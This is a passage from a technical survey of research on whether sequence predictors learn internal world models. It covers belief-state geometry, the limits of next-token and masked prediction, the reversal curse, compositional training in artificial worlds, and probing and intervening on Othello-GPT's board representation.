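*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether networks trained to predict the next token represent beliefs of this kind. The researchers generated sequences of the letters A, B and C from a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states, and trained a small transformer to predict the next letter. The training data included only the letters, not the states.

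A belief about three states consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so we can draw it as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Each letter moves the point according to Bayes' rule. Because the same three updates apply repeatedly, the points an ideal observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers could calculate this fractal from the process alone, before looking at the network.

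They then recorded the network's residual stream, the list of 64 numbers for each token that the layers update. They calculated the correct belief for each input and fitted a linear regression, called a linear probe, from these 64 numbers to the belief's three probabilities. When they plotted the probe's outputs, the points closely matched the predicted fractal.

A regression with 64 inputs might produce an attractive shape by accident, so the researchers ran several checks. They fitted the regression to 20% of the data and found the same fractal in the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression mapped every input to the centre of the triangle. The fractal appeared gradually during training and became more accurate as the loss fell.

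Mess3 is a fairly easy test of whether the network represents more than it needs to predict the next token, because different beliefs give different probabilities for that token. A network that predicts those probabilities correctly has to preserve nearly everything in the belief anyway. The researchers therefore used another process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first one was, but the first still matters because it helps determine the third.

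An observer of this process can be in 36 different belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next bit. Shai and colleagues could not recover the beliefs by regression from the activations of any single layer, but they could from the activations of all the layers combined. Distances between the recovered points matched distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than distances between next-bit probabilities (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept information that does not help predict the next bit but helps predict later ones. The evidence that it kept a single, usable record of the belief is weaker, because combining the layers gives the regression many more numbers to work with.

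The experiment shows that beliefs can be decoded from the network, but not that the network uses them. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether it updates its beliefs by anything like Bayes' rule. They also mention a transformer, built by hand by Rick Goldstein, that predicts the three-bit process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. So perfect prediction doesn't require the geometry they found, although ordinary training produced it.

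### Larger processes and real text

The processes in these experiments had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. Shai and colleagues point out that a full belief for a board game or a natural language would contain far more numbers than the residual stream. A network would have to compress that belief somehow.

A predictor can track fewer numbers by keeping separate beliefs about separate parts of the world. If a process consists of ten independent parts with three states each, it has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 joint states, and an arbitrary belief about them takes 59,048 numbers. Ten separate beliefs take only 20. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) argues that transformers divide their beliefs this way. Dividing them loses no information if the parts are independent, but it can if the parts affect one another. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the theory to agents that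 exchange information, and treats each agent's belief as a component of the belief about the whole system.

*Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) examined processes that have compact descriptions in the mathematics of quantum theory but that ordinary models with a finite number of hidden states can only approximate. The networks ran on ordinary computers, but their activations matched the geometry of the compact description better than that of the approximations. The paper reports similar results across different architectures. Infinitely many hidden-state models can generate the same data, so the match doesn't mean that the networks had learned the true mechanism.

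There is less evidence from real text. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) used a language model to write ordinary-looking text while steering its activations according to a hidden variable, which moved between states with known probabilities. Because the experimenters controlled the variable, they could calculate the correct beliefs about it. They found the predicted belief geometry in transformers trained on the text. The representations of the variable's states also formed a ring, as expected, but it was no longer visible in the two directions along which the representations varied most. The paper suggests that each state may also be part of other hidden variables. If so, a language model could contain a belief that is hard to find without knowing what to look for.

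*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looked for belief states that had not been deliberately built in. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks activations down into features, only a few of which are active on any input. The researchers searched for groups of features that together formed a simplex, which is a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. They warn that features can also form a simplex without representing any uncertainty, if each covers a different range of one ordinary variable, such as position in a sentence. Only one group passed both main tests, which were whether position in the simplex helped to predict the text and whether changing that position affected the model's output as expected. The researchers describe their findings as preliminary.

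### When the next token is not enough

Causal states are the smallest summary for predicting futures of every length. A model that only has to predict the next token may need less. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. A walker starts at position 1 on a line of five positions. At each step, it moves left, stays or moves right, choosing with equal probability among the moves that don't leave the line. The data record only the moves.

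| Position | Possible next moves | Two steps left? | Two steps right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay, right | no | yes |
| 2 | left, stay, right | no | yes |
| 3 | left, stay, right | yes | yes |
| 4 | left, stay, right | yes | no |
| 5 | left, stay | yes | no |

Positions 2, 3 and 4 allow the same next moves, so a model can treat them as one position and still predict the next move perfectly, which is called next-token coarsening. The positions differ when we look two moves ahead. The walker can take two steps left from position 3, with a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, but not from position 2, because it reaches the end of the line after one. Similarly, it can take two steps right from positions 2 and 3 but not from position 4. The five positions are therefore five causal states, but a model needs to separate only three groups to predict the next token.

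Shalizi and Crutchfield build the causal states through the same kind of refinement. They first group histories by the probabilities of the next token, then split the groups by the probabilities of the next two tokens, the next three, and so on. They also note that if only futures up to a certain length matter, a model can merge some causal states and predict just as well with less memory.

How far a model can merge states and still predict the next token optimally depends on the data as well as the rules. Vafa and colleagues group states by which next tokens are legal, but the training loss depends on how probable those tokens are. For this walker, both ways of grouping positions give the same result. If the walker usually stepped right from position 2 and left from position 3, an optimal model would have to distinguish these positions even to predict the next move. Human game records contain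 many such preferences, so predicting them can require a model to know more about the board than predicting random legal moves does.

### Models that can reread and models that cannot

Shai and colleagues give an intuitive reason why next-token training might teach a model about the entire future. Two beliefs that give the same probabilities for the next token may give different probabilities for later tokens, and a model that has discarded the difference between them will predict those later tokens less well. This argument works well for a recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size list of numbers. It can't reread earlier tokens, so it can't recover anything it leaves out of the list.

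Suppose a recurrent network uses the same internal state for positions 2 and 3, and the walker then steps left. The walker is now at position 1 or 2, but the network's state doesn't distinguish them, even though another step left is possible only from position 2. If the two positions are equally likely, the network's best prediction is 1/6 for "left" and 5/12 for each of the other two moves. Its average loss on that move is 0.19 bits higher than if its state identified the position. Merging positions 2 and 3 therefore raises the loss one step later, and training can lower it by separating them.

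Shalizi and Shalizi state the general result that a summary is sufficient for predicting the entire future if it is sufficient for predicting the next token and each new summary can be calculated from the previous one and the new token alone. If two histories have the same summary, they will still share one after the same token is added to both, and after every later token they have in common. A model that uses the summary will therefore always make the same predictions for both. If all those predictions are correct, the two histories have the same future. *Generative sequence modeling for infinite memory processes via predictive states* (2026) extends this result from discrete tokens to more general data, including continuous values.

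A transformer doesn't satisfy the condition about updating, because it can consult all the earlier tokens in its context. It might add up the walker's moves to find that the position is 3, use this to predict that all three moves are possible, and pass on only "not at an end" to its final layer. When the next token arrives, it can add up the moves again. *The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) proves that a next-token predictor can be perfect even if the representation from which it calculates its output doesn't contain enough information to generate the rest of the sequence with the right probabilities. The paper calls any representation that does contain enough information a belief state.

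They proved the same for models that predict several future tokens separately. Suppose the next two tokens are coin tosses that always match after one history and always differ after another. Each token, taken alone, is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both cases, so a model can get each token's probabilities right without distinguishing the two histories. It would need to distinguish them only if it predicted the tokens jointly, or predicted the second given the first.

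By the chain rule, a model that gives the right next-token probabilities after every possible history also gives the right probabilities for every longer future. For example, if a history ends at position 2 and the next token is a step left, the model will give another step left a probability of zero. Its behaviour over several steps therefore distinguishes all five positions, but its activations at any one moment may not, particularly in the final layer. This matters for reading the position from the activations, or for training the model on a new task that depends on the position.

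A transformer may well represent the full state anyway. In the walker example, the simplest way to tell whether the walker is at an end is to calculate its position, so an intermediate layer could represent the position even if the final layer loses it. The network can also use activations from earlier tokens when it processes later ones, so information it computes early can reduce the computation needed later. Both explanations would fit the result on the three-bit process, where Shai and colleagues found the beliefs across the layers but not in the last one. They say the theorem's implications are "much less obvious" for transformers than for recurrent networks, and they hypothesize that the full belief must be somewhere in the layers.

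Recurrent networks are under more pressure to track the state, but they may not do so. The theorem assumes perfect prediction, and a real network can merge states if the difference rarely affects the loss, as the ten-token window does in the even process. A network with a large memory could also store a short sequence of tokens instead of computing the state. Still, when Vafa and colleagues tested trained models on the line, the transformer did worse than the recurrent and similar models.

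Researchers can try to train a transformer to compress its history. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) observes that a transformer has no inherent reason to do this, because it can look back without restriction. The paper adopts an extra training objective from *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) that makes each internal representation predictable from the previous one and the new token. Hu and colleagues instead give a model the beginning and end of a sequence and train it to predict both the token after the beginning and the token before the end. They prove that if this model predicts perfectly, its representation of the beginning is a belief state, because the model can use that representation to generate the whole continuation backwards from the last token.

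## From local predictions to global structure

People who expect prediction to produce a world model often claim that enough small predictions, each about one token or one gap in a text, force the model to learn about the whole. This claim is partly mathematical, because correct local predictions can determine the probabilities of entire texts. The rest is about how networks behave, particularly whether a network that learns many separate facts also learns what they imply together.

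### What the chain rule guarantees

By the chain rule, an autoregressive model that gets every next-token probability right also gets the probability of every possible sequence right. Young, Chen and You (2023), in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*, show that a complete set of next-token predictions contains exactly as much information as the joint distribution over sequences. With a vocabulary of V tokens and sequences of length L, each has Vᴸ − 1 free numbers. For two bits, that is three numbers, one for the first bit and one for the second bit after each possible first bit.

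Because the counts match, next-token predictions can never contradict one another. Any set of them defines a joint distribution, even if they come from an untrained network. Their consistency is therefore no evidence that a model has learned anything.

The guarantee also concerns one direction of reading. A joint distribution over two tokens determines the probability of the first given the second, by Bayes' rule:

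p(x₁ | x₂) = p(x₁) p(x₂ | x₁) / Σ p(x′) p(x₂ | x′),

where the sum runs over every possible first token x′. Someone with an autoregressive model could work this out by trying each candidate for the first token and checking how well it predicts the second. The network doesn't do this when it reads a prompt from left to right. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, make the point more generally. A sequence of D tokens can be split into predictions in D! different orders, which is 120 for a sequence of five. All of them give the same product if the probabilities are right, but a network that is excellent at the order it trained on may be poor at the others.

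### Filling one blank at a time

A masked predictor learns the probability of each token given all the others, which statisticians call a full conditional. Full conditionals don't multiply into the joint distribution, but they often determine it. Suppose a corpus contains only four phrases, with these frequencies:

| | tea | milk |
|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| cold | 0.1 | 0.3 |

A perfect masked predictor gives "tea" a probability of 5/6 after "hot" and 1/4 after "cold". It gives "hot" a probability of 5/6 before "tea" and 1/4 before "milk". We can recover the whole table from these four numbers. We start by giving "cold milk" a weight of 1. Before "milk", "hot" is a third as likely as "cold", so "hot milk" gets 1/3. After "hot", "tea" is five times as likely as "milk", so "hot tea" gets 5/3. After "cold", "tea" is a third as likely as "milk", so "cold tea" gets 1/3. The weights add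 up to 10/3, and dividing each by this total gives back the table's probabilities of 0.3, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1.

The same method works for longer sequences. To compare the probabilities of two sequences x and y, change y into x one token at a time and multiply the ratios:

p(x) / p(y) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁, yᵢ₊₁…y_L) / p(yᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁, yᵢ₊₁…y_L).

Brook's lemma shows that the full conditionals, the probabilities of each token given all the others, determine the joint distribution when every combination of tokens has a positive probability. The statistician Julian Besag developed the idea in the 1970s and proposed fitting models by maximising the product of the full conditionals, which he called the pseudo-likelihood. Masked prediction with one blank per example has the same objective. *Promises and Pitfalls of Generative Masked Language Modeling* (2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, predicting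 more tokens jointly makes better use of the data but takes more computation. When the model predicts all the tokens jointly, the pseudo-likelihood becomes the ordinary likelihood.

Without the condition about positive probabilities, full conditionals may not determine the joint distribution. Suppose two bits are always equal. A masked predictor can learn to predict either bit from the other with certainty, giving it zero loss. But its predictions don't determine whether 00 makes up half the data or 99% of it, because both cases give the same full conditionals. Brook's lemma fails here because changing 00 into 11 one bit at a time leads through 01 or 10, which never occur. An autoregressive model has to predict the first bit without seeing the second, so it does learn how common 00 is. Text often contains similar repetition. If a character's name appears twice in a passage and only one occurrence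 is masked, the model can copy the other without learning anything about who the character is.

Nearly perfect local predictions can also contradict each other about the whole distribution when two bits are almost always equal. Suppose 00 and 11 are equally common, and the bits differ once in a thousand cases. The model gets three of its four predictions exactly right, but when the second bit is 0, it gives the first a probability of 0.002 of being 1, instead of 0.001. This mistake raises its average loss in that context by about 0.0004 bits. If we compare 00 with 11 by way of 10, the model's predictions imply that 11 is twice as common, but by way of 01, they imply that the two are equally common.

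Such contradictions are possible because a masked predictor gives more numbers than are needed to determine a joint distribution. We used only three ratios to recover the table of drinks. The fourth, the odds of "hot" against "cold" before "tea", had to agree with the other three, but nothing in a network's design ensures that agreement.

Torroba Hennigen and Kim (2023), in *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models*, measured the problem in BERT by masking pairs of tokens in real sentences. If BERT's full conditionals were compatible, Besag's method would recover a joint distribution that agreed with all of them. The recovered distribution did not, and it often predicted the pairs very badly. On adjacent tokens in one dataset, this method gave the smaller BERT a perplexity of 589 per token, about the uncertainty of choosing among 589 equally likely tokens. Treating the two masked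 tokens as independent gave 75. They then searched for the joint distribution whose conditionals were closest to BERT's, and its perplexity was only 22. In some cases this distribution also predicted single tokens slightly better than BERT did. BERT's local predictions evidently contained useful information about the pair that no single prediction used.

Larger models still contain these contradictions. Young and colleagues calculated one of RoBERTa's conditionals from seven others and compared it with the value the model gave directly. The two differed by a factor of about 2.2 on average, in both the base and large versions. UL2, a model with 20 billion parameters, gave different answers to the same multiple-choice question 14% of the time when only the pattern of masks changed.

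They also make it awkward to generate text. One method is to mask a token, draw a replacement from the model, and repeat this at other positions. In the example with equal bits, this procedure never leaves 00 if it starts there. *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (Sana, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) proves a milder version of this for sentences. When the model is confident enough at each position, the procedure takes exponentially long to leave a group of sentences with similar meanings.

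### How much to hide

The masking rate, which is the share of the input that is hidden, affects whether a model can predict the hidden parts from nearby clues alone. BERT hides 15% of tokens. If these are chosen at random, both neighbours of a hidden token are also hidden only about once in 44 cases. But many words can fit between the same neighbours, so predicting the hidden one can still require knowledge of grammar, the topic or facts.

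A missing patch of a photograph is much easier to predict from its surroundings. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021), which describes a vision system that fills in missing patches, observes that a network can recover a patch from its neighbours "with little high-level" understanding, as with a patch of sky surrounded by more sky. If the system hid 15% of patches, all four patches adjacent to a missing one would also be missing in about one in 2,000 cases. It hides 75%, which raises this to about a third of cases. For video, where successive frames repeat most of their content, *Masked Autoencoders As Spatiotemporal Learners* (2022) reports the best results at 90%.

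In *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?*, Wettig, Gao and colleagues (2022) found that masking 40% of tokens works better than masking 15% for models the size of the larger BERT, judging by how well the models later learned other language tasks. Raising the rate makes each prediction harder, but it also gives the model more predictions to learn from, so we can't credit the whole improvement to the loss of nearby clues. The best rate also depends on how the masked tokens are arranged, because masking whole spans removes nearby clues with fewer masked tokens than masking scattered ones does.

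Hiding more of an image helps only up to a point. *Understanding Masked Autoencoders via Hierarchical Latent Variable Models* (2023) treats an image as generated by a hierarchy of latent variables, from general content down to fine detail. The masking rate and patch size determine which of these variables affect both the visible and the masked parts, and therefore which ones a network can recover. In the paper's experiments, networks trained with moderate settings often captured high-level information, while those trained with extreme settings captured more low-level detail. A high masking rate blocks the easiest shortcut, but the network may still find another one instead of learning about objects.

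### A city inferred from its distances

This mathematics does not show whether a network combines facts that it learned from separate examples. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Connecting the Dots* by fine-tuning GPT-3.5, or training it further on a small set of new data. They replaced the names of five cities with labels such as "City 50337" and trained the model on statements of each city's distance and direction from known cities.

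The distance from one known city puts City 50337 somewhere on a circle around that city. A second circle usually narrows the location to two points, and a third shows which is correct. Each training example contained only one measurement, so no single example was enough to locate the city. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from City 50337, and the researchers added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to ones it had memorised earlier.

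The hidden city was Paris. When asked directly which cities the labels stood for, the trained models named the right one 56% of the time on average. They could also answer questions about the country and the local food, although the new training data contained only distances and directions. They had to answer without writing out any reasoning first. When the researchers put up to 200 of the measurements in the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5, it essentially failed, which suggests that the fine-tuned models had combined the evidence during training rather than while answering.

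Models showed similar abilities in other tasks. Models trained on coin flips gave probabilities that showed, in 22 of 24 cases, whether the coin had landed heads 70% or 80% of the time. Distinguishing these with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. Models trained on pairs of inputs and outputs could often write down the function that connected them, such as x + 14. They did much worse when the data came from an unlabelled mixture of two functions.

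This is good evidence that many local predictions can teach a model a fact that none of them states. But GPT-3.5 already knew how far cities are from each other, so it only had to attach a new label to a place it knew. The experiment doesn't show that a network could build a map of the world from distances alone, and the researchers consider the ability to infer unstated facts unreliable for complicated structures.

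### Facts learned in one direction

Models often fail at a much simpler inference, reversing a fact they have learned. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The largest model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when asked who composed the work, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when asked who Uriah Hawthorne is. If it had learned a fact with the name first and was then given the description, it assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one.

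Paraphrases, larger models and extra facts stated in both orders didn't help. The researchers found a similar pattern with facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, but given the parent's name, it could identify the celebrity in only 33%. This comparison is less conclusive, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training data.

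GPT-4 can easily reverse a statement that appears in its prompt, so the difficulty is in using a fact stored in the weights, not in the logic. The result is also consistent with the chain rule. "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of…" and "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is…" are different strings, and a model can predict one perfectly without any constraint on the other. But texts that contain a fact in one order often contain it in the other, so a model that had learned this pattern should at least assign the reversed sentence a higher probability. Berglund and colleagues found no sign of such an increase.

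*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains the failure in a one-layer transformer. We can think of the transformer's weights as a table with a row for each cue and a column for each answer. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" raises the entry that leads from Alice to Bob. The entry that leads from Bob to Alice is elsewhere in the table, and training leaves it no larger than the entries for other possible wives, so every candidate gets the same score. This explanation depends on a very simple model, but *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) reports the same failure in small transformers with different vocabularies, embedding sizes and numbers of layers.

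One way to fix the reversal curse is to train on reversed text. Reversing individual tokens doesn't work in Kitouni and colleagues' tests, because answering a question about a name requires the whole name in its normal order. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) therefore keeps names intact and reverses the text around them, which greatly improves performance on reversal tasks.

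Masked prediction can also help, depending on the masking rate. Kitouni and colleagues trained models to match keys with values, each several tokens long. The autoregressive model scored 100% forwards and 0% backwards. A masked model with a fixed rate scored only about 20% in either direction. One reason is that a low rate rarely hides a whole key or value, so the model can usually fill in the hidden part from the rest. A model whose masking rate varied at random between 0 and 100% scored 100% in both directions. On a harder test with invented biographies, it scored 68% backwards, while the autoregressive model still scored zero.

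*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) suggests that models trained with masking store each fact twice, once in each direction, rather than in a single undirected record. When the researchers never masked the first name in facts of the form "A is more dangerous than B", but still masked the other parts, accuracy on the reverse question fell to zero. Masking had worked because it sometimes made the model predict A from B, which is the reverse question itself. Inside the successful models, the representation of a fact was about as far from that of its reverse as from other facts, and a linear probe couldn't detect a general "reverse this" operation. The researchers point out that a linear probe could miss a more complicated connection.

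Ma and colleagues get some reversal without training on reversed facts. They add statements that provide no new information, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". A Llama model with a billion parameters then correctly answered about half of the questions about Bob's wife, compared with almost none before. The method worked nearly perfectly for one-token names but only 10% of the time for three-token names, and the plainer statement "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't help at all. The result fits Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that the model must be trained to produce the name that comes first in the original fact, since Alice is the answer in "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". Even so, the model had to connect "Alice's husband" with Bob by itself.

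Treutlein and colleagues' models could calculate a function's input from its output, despite being trained only in the other direction. The researchers suggest that GPT-3.5 could already invert simple functions. A model that has learned that f adds 14 can therefore invert it by subtracting 14. A model trained on "Alice's husband is Bob" has no comparable rule for getting from Bob to Alice. These models seem to combine new facts well when the facts fit a structure they have already learned, and poorly when the facts are arbitrary links between new names.

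### Worlds governed by a hidden rule

To separate learning a structure from already having one, researchers need to start with an untrained network. Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, built artificial worlds with 1,024 numbered states and a few actions. Each action leads from every state to some state, mostly at random, except that the whole world obeys one of these rules:

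- **Inverse:** R undoes L.
- **Commutativity:** F followed by R leads to the same place as R followed by F.
- **Composition:** A followed by B leads to the same place as C.
- **Periodicity:** repeating A a certain number of times leads back to the start.
- **Copy:** A and B always lead to the same place.

A rule like this lets someone infer transitions they have never seen. If R undoes L, and L leads from state 2 to state 1, then R must lead from 1 to 2. Detkov and Thomson never gave the networks the rule. They kept 5% of the transitions out of training, choosing only ones that followed from the rule and the remaining transitions.

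The experiment compared two ways of training on the same paths. For example, one path starts at 3, goes L to 2, and goes L again to 1. In next-state training, the network predicts 2 from "3, L" and then 1 from "3, L, 2, L". In compositional training, it predicts 2 from "3, L" and 1 from "3, L, L". It has to predict the same states in both cases, but in compositional training it doesn't receive the 2 as input.

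| Test | Next-state training | Compositional training |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial worlds: inverse, commutativity, composition | chance | 96% on average |
| Artificial worlds: periodicity | chance | chance |
| Artificial worlds: copy | succeeds | 100% |
| Simulated house, images: inverse | 50% | 83% |
| Simulated house, images: commutativity | 51% | 93% |
| Simulated house, state labels: inverse | chance | 94% |
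| Simulated house, state labels: commutativity | chance | 98% |
| Wikidata: predecessor and successor | about 1% | 45% |
| Wikidata: parent and grandparent | about 1% | 73% |
| Wikidata: parent and child | fails | fails |

In the artificial worlds, transformers, recurrent networks and state-space models trained to predict the next state all learned the transitions they saw but failed on the unseen ones, except under the copy rule. Detkov and Thomson also tried transformers with up to 10 million parameters, versions of the inverse world eight times larger, and twice as many training steps. Accuracy on the unseen transitions in the inverse world never exceeded 0.4%, while a compositionally trained transformer reached 97%.

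When a network gave the wrong destination for an action, it often gave the destination of a different action from the same state. These copy errors made up 64% of the mistakes after next-state training and 36% after compositional training. The networks behaved as if the actions were interchangeable, even though they led to different places from nearly every state in the data.

Next-state training may fail because the network always receives the current state, such as the 2 in "3, L, 2, L". It can therefore minimise the loss by learning a table with one row for each state and action, and the loss does not reward connecting the rows. When the 2 is missing, the network must work out from "3, L" where it is and then apply the next L. If it uses the same internal representation for "3, L" as for 2, whatever it learns about one also applies to the other. This explanation is only plausible, because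 a network could instead memorise the result of every pair of actions, and Detkov and Thomson's results measure accuracy, not what the representations contain.

Compositional training requires many steps and many examples. In the inverse world, transformers had learned every seen transition after 1,200 steps but needed about 16,000 to get half of the unseen ones right. In a composition world, accuracy was 2% when the training data included 31 examples of the rule, 24% with 256 and 93% with 922. No amount of composition helped with periodicity, even when the training paths were long enough to go all the way around a loop. Since the networks could learn the other rules, this failure shows that hiding intermediate states isn't a general way to discover structure.

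Detkov and Thomson recorded what an agent saw as it moved left, right, forward and back in the simulated house. The rules held about 80% of the time because the agent sometimes bumped into things, and the tests used places where they held. Next-state training led to scores of about 50%, compared with 41% and 44% for a trivial method that shifts the pixels of the current image and chooses the most similar picture. When the researchers replaced the images with state labels, next-state training fell to chance, so most of its success with images had probably come from visual similarity.

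Pretrained language models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters were fine-tuned on family and succession relations from the database Wikidata, with new names for the people. The next-state version of a path was a sentence such as "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", and the compositional version was "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". The models were then tested on completing statements about relations they hadn't seen, such as "Dana's grandparent is".

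The high score on grandparents is partly due to a shortcut. The training data could include "Dana's parent's parent is Vera", so a model only needed to learn that "grandparent" means "parent's parent". In an artificial composition world, removing such shortcuts lowered accuracy from 92% to 50%, so the networks used them but didn't depend on them entirely.

The failure on parents and children is another case of the reversal curse. One cause may be that parents can have several children, so "child" isn't an exact inverse of "parent". When the researchers tested this in artificial family trees, compositional training gave 99% accuracy with one child per parent. Accuracy fell to 63% when 10% of parents had a second child, and to 3% or less when at least three quarters did. Most real-world relations branch in this way, which makes the near-perfect results for exact inverses less impressive.

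### Inferences that depend on other inferences

In all these tests, a single application of the rule was enough to find the missing transition. Detkov and Thomson also asked what happens when one inference depends on another. Suppose F and R commute, and a network has seen that F leads from 1 to 0, R leads from 0 to 2, and R leads from 1 to 3. Applying F then R from state 1 leads to 2, so applying R then F must also lead to 2. Since R leads from 1 to 3, F must lead from 3 to 2. If the network has also seen that R leads from 3 to 5 and from 2 to 4, it follows that F leads from 5 to 4, but this inference requires first working out that F leads from 3 to 2.

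The researchers call the number of rounds needed the proof depth. After compositional training on paths of two actions, a transformer got 95% of transitions right at depth one, 49% at depth two, 15% at depth three and 5% at depth four. Beyond that, it did no better than chance. Training on longer paths of four actions raised accuracy to 95% at depth two and to about 20% on the deepest inferences.

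The transformer also learned the depths in order, taking roughly twice as long for each of the first four. It got an inference right before learning the transitions that inference depended on in only 3% of cases, compared with 11% when the researchers shuffled transitions that became available at the same depth. So the network may have been building each conclusion on earlier ones, but if it was, the process was slow and errors accumulated quickly.

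### From small worlds to large models

These experiments test a case in which the network always sees the full state, so every prediction has a local solution. They don't show that next-token training fails to produce global knowledge in general. Ordinary text rarely gives the full state. In a novel, for example, a reader has to work out who is in the room from who came in and who left. Predicting what happens next in such a text is somewhat like compositional training, but the author decides which states to leave out, and the model seldom gets feedback on what it inferred about them.

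Text also repeats the same relation in many forms. A large corpus may say in one place that Ines is Dana's mother, in another that Dana is Ines's daughter, and in a third that Vera is Dana's grandmother. A model can therefore learn both directions of a well-known fact without inferring either from the other. The gap appears with facts that the corpus states rarely or always in the same order, which is also where inference would help a model most. The small networks were trained repeatedly on the same few thousand transitions, which gave them time to learn the rule long after they had memorised the facts, whereas a language model may see an obscure fact only a few times.

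A pretrained model, however, doesn't start from random weights. It has already learned about cities, functions and grandparents, and Treutlein and colleagues' results show how much this can help. The states in the artificial worlds are arbitrary numbers, so prior information about them can't help a network fill in a missing transition. This removes a confounder from the test, but also makes it harder than most problems language models are given.

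In the Wikidata tests, which are the closest link between the two settings, the wording of the training sentences made a large difference, as it did in the small worlds. But the largest of those models had 4 billion parameters, and the researchers fine-tuned them on facts about only 512 people. We don't know whether much larger models would show the same gap, or whether writing out their reasoning would close it. Reasoning in writing may help less than expected with reversal, because a model given only the name of Tom Cruise's mother has to produce his name before it can check the answer.

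Records of board games are an intermediate case. A network that predicts the next move from the earlier moves doesn't get the current board as input. It has the same difficulty as a compositionally trained network, but it predicts moves instead of positions. If networks learn to track the state because it is hidden from them, game records are a good place to look for a world model.

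## World state found inside trained predictors

If researchers can recover the board state from the activations of a network that predicts moves, either the network or the researchers' probe has computed that state. Much of the effort in these experiments goes into determining which one did.

To train a probe, researchers run the network on thousands of games and save its activations after each move. A short program applies the rules of the game to compute the true board after each move. For each square, a linear probe calculates a score for each possible content, such as a black disc, a white disc or nothing. Each score is a weighted sum of the activations, so a probe with 512 activations and three possible contents has 1,536 weights per square. The researchers fit the weights on some of the games and measure the probe's errors on the others.

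A probe's error rate means little without a comparison, because even an untrained network with random weights passes on some information about the moves it received. Researchers therefore fit the same kind of probe to an untrained network and compare the error rates. They also prefer linear probes, which can compute less of the answer themselves.

An activation intervention tests whether the network uses the board, which a probe alone does not. If the probe computed the board from information the network doesn't use, editing the activations to change that board should have no systematic effect on the predicted moves.

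### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and every trapped disc changes colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from the earlier ones. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can put a disc, and nothing in the input indicated which squares were neighbours.

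The researchers trained separate copies of the network on two sets of games: about 140,000 between human players, many of them experts, and 20 million made up of random legal moves. The network's top prediction was illegal 93.29% of the time before training, 5.17% after training on the human games, and 0.01% after training on the random games. To check for memorisation, the researchers trained another network without any game that began with one particular opening move, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02% on sequences it had never seen.

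The probes gave these error rates for the contents of a square, at the best layer in each case:

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on human games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe had an extra layer, so it could calculate part of the board itself. But the extra layer helped very little on the untrained network, so the probe can't have been calculating the board just from a record of the moves. It could still have been combining simpler facts that the trained network had computed and used for something else, which is why the researchers also needed an intervention.

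They picked a disc and adjusted the activations x in small steps until the probe reported the opposite colour:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x,

where L is the probe's loss for the desired board and α is the size of the step. They repeated this at every layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers would otherwise pick up unedited information about the board. If the new board had N legal moves, they compared these with the network's N most probable moves and counted both the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it left out. Over 1,000 positions, there were 0.12 of these errors on average, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone.

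They edited another 1,000 positions to produce boards that can't occur in a legal game. The average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have memorised which moves follow these boards, because no game record leads to them. This is some of the best evidence that a predictor can use an internal board to choose its output.

### Mine and yours

The linear probes did poorly because of how the researchers had labelled the discs. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network but labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" instead of "black" or "white", depending on whose turn it was. With the new labels, a linear probe got 99.6% of squares right, compared with 75% with the old ones.

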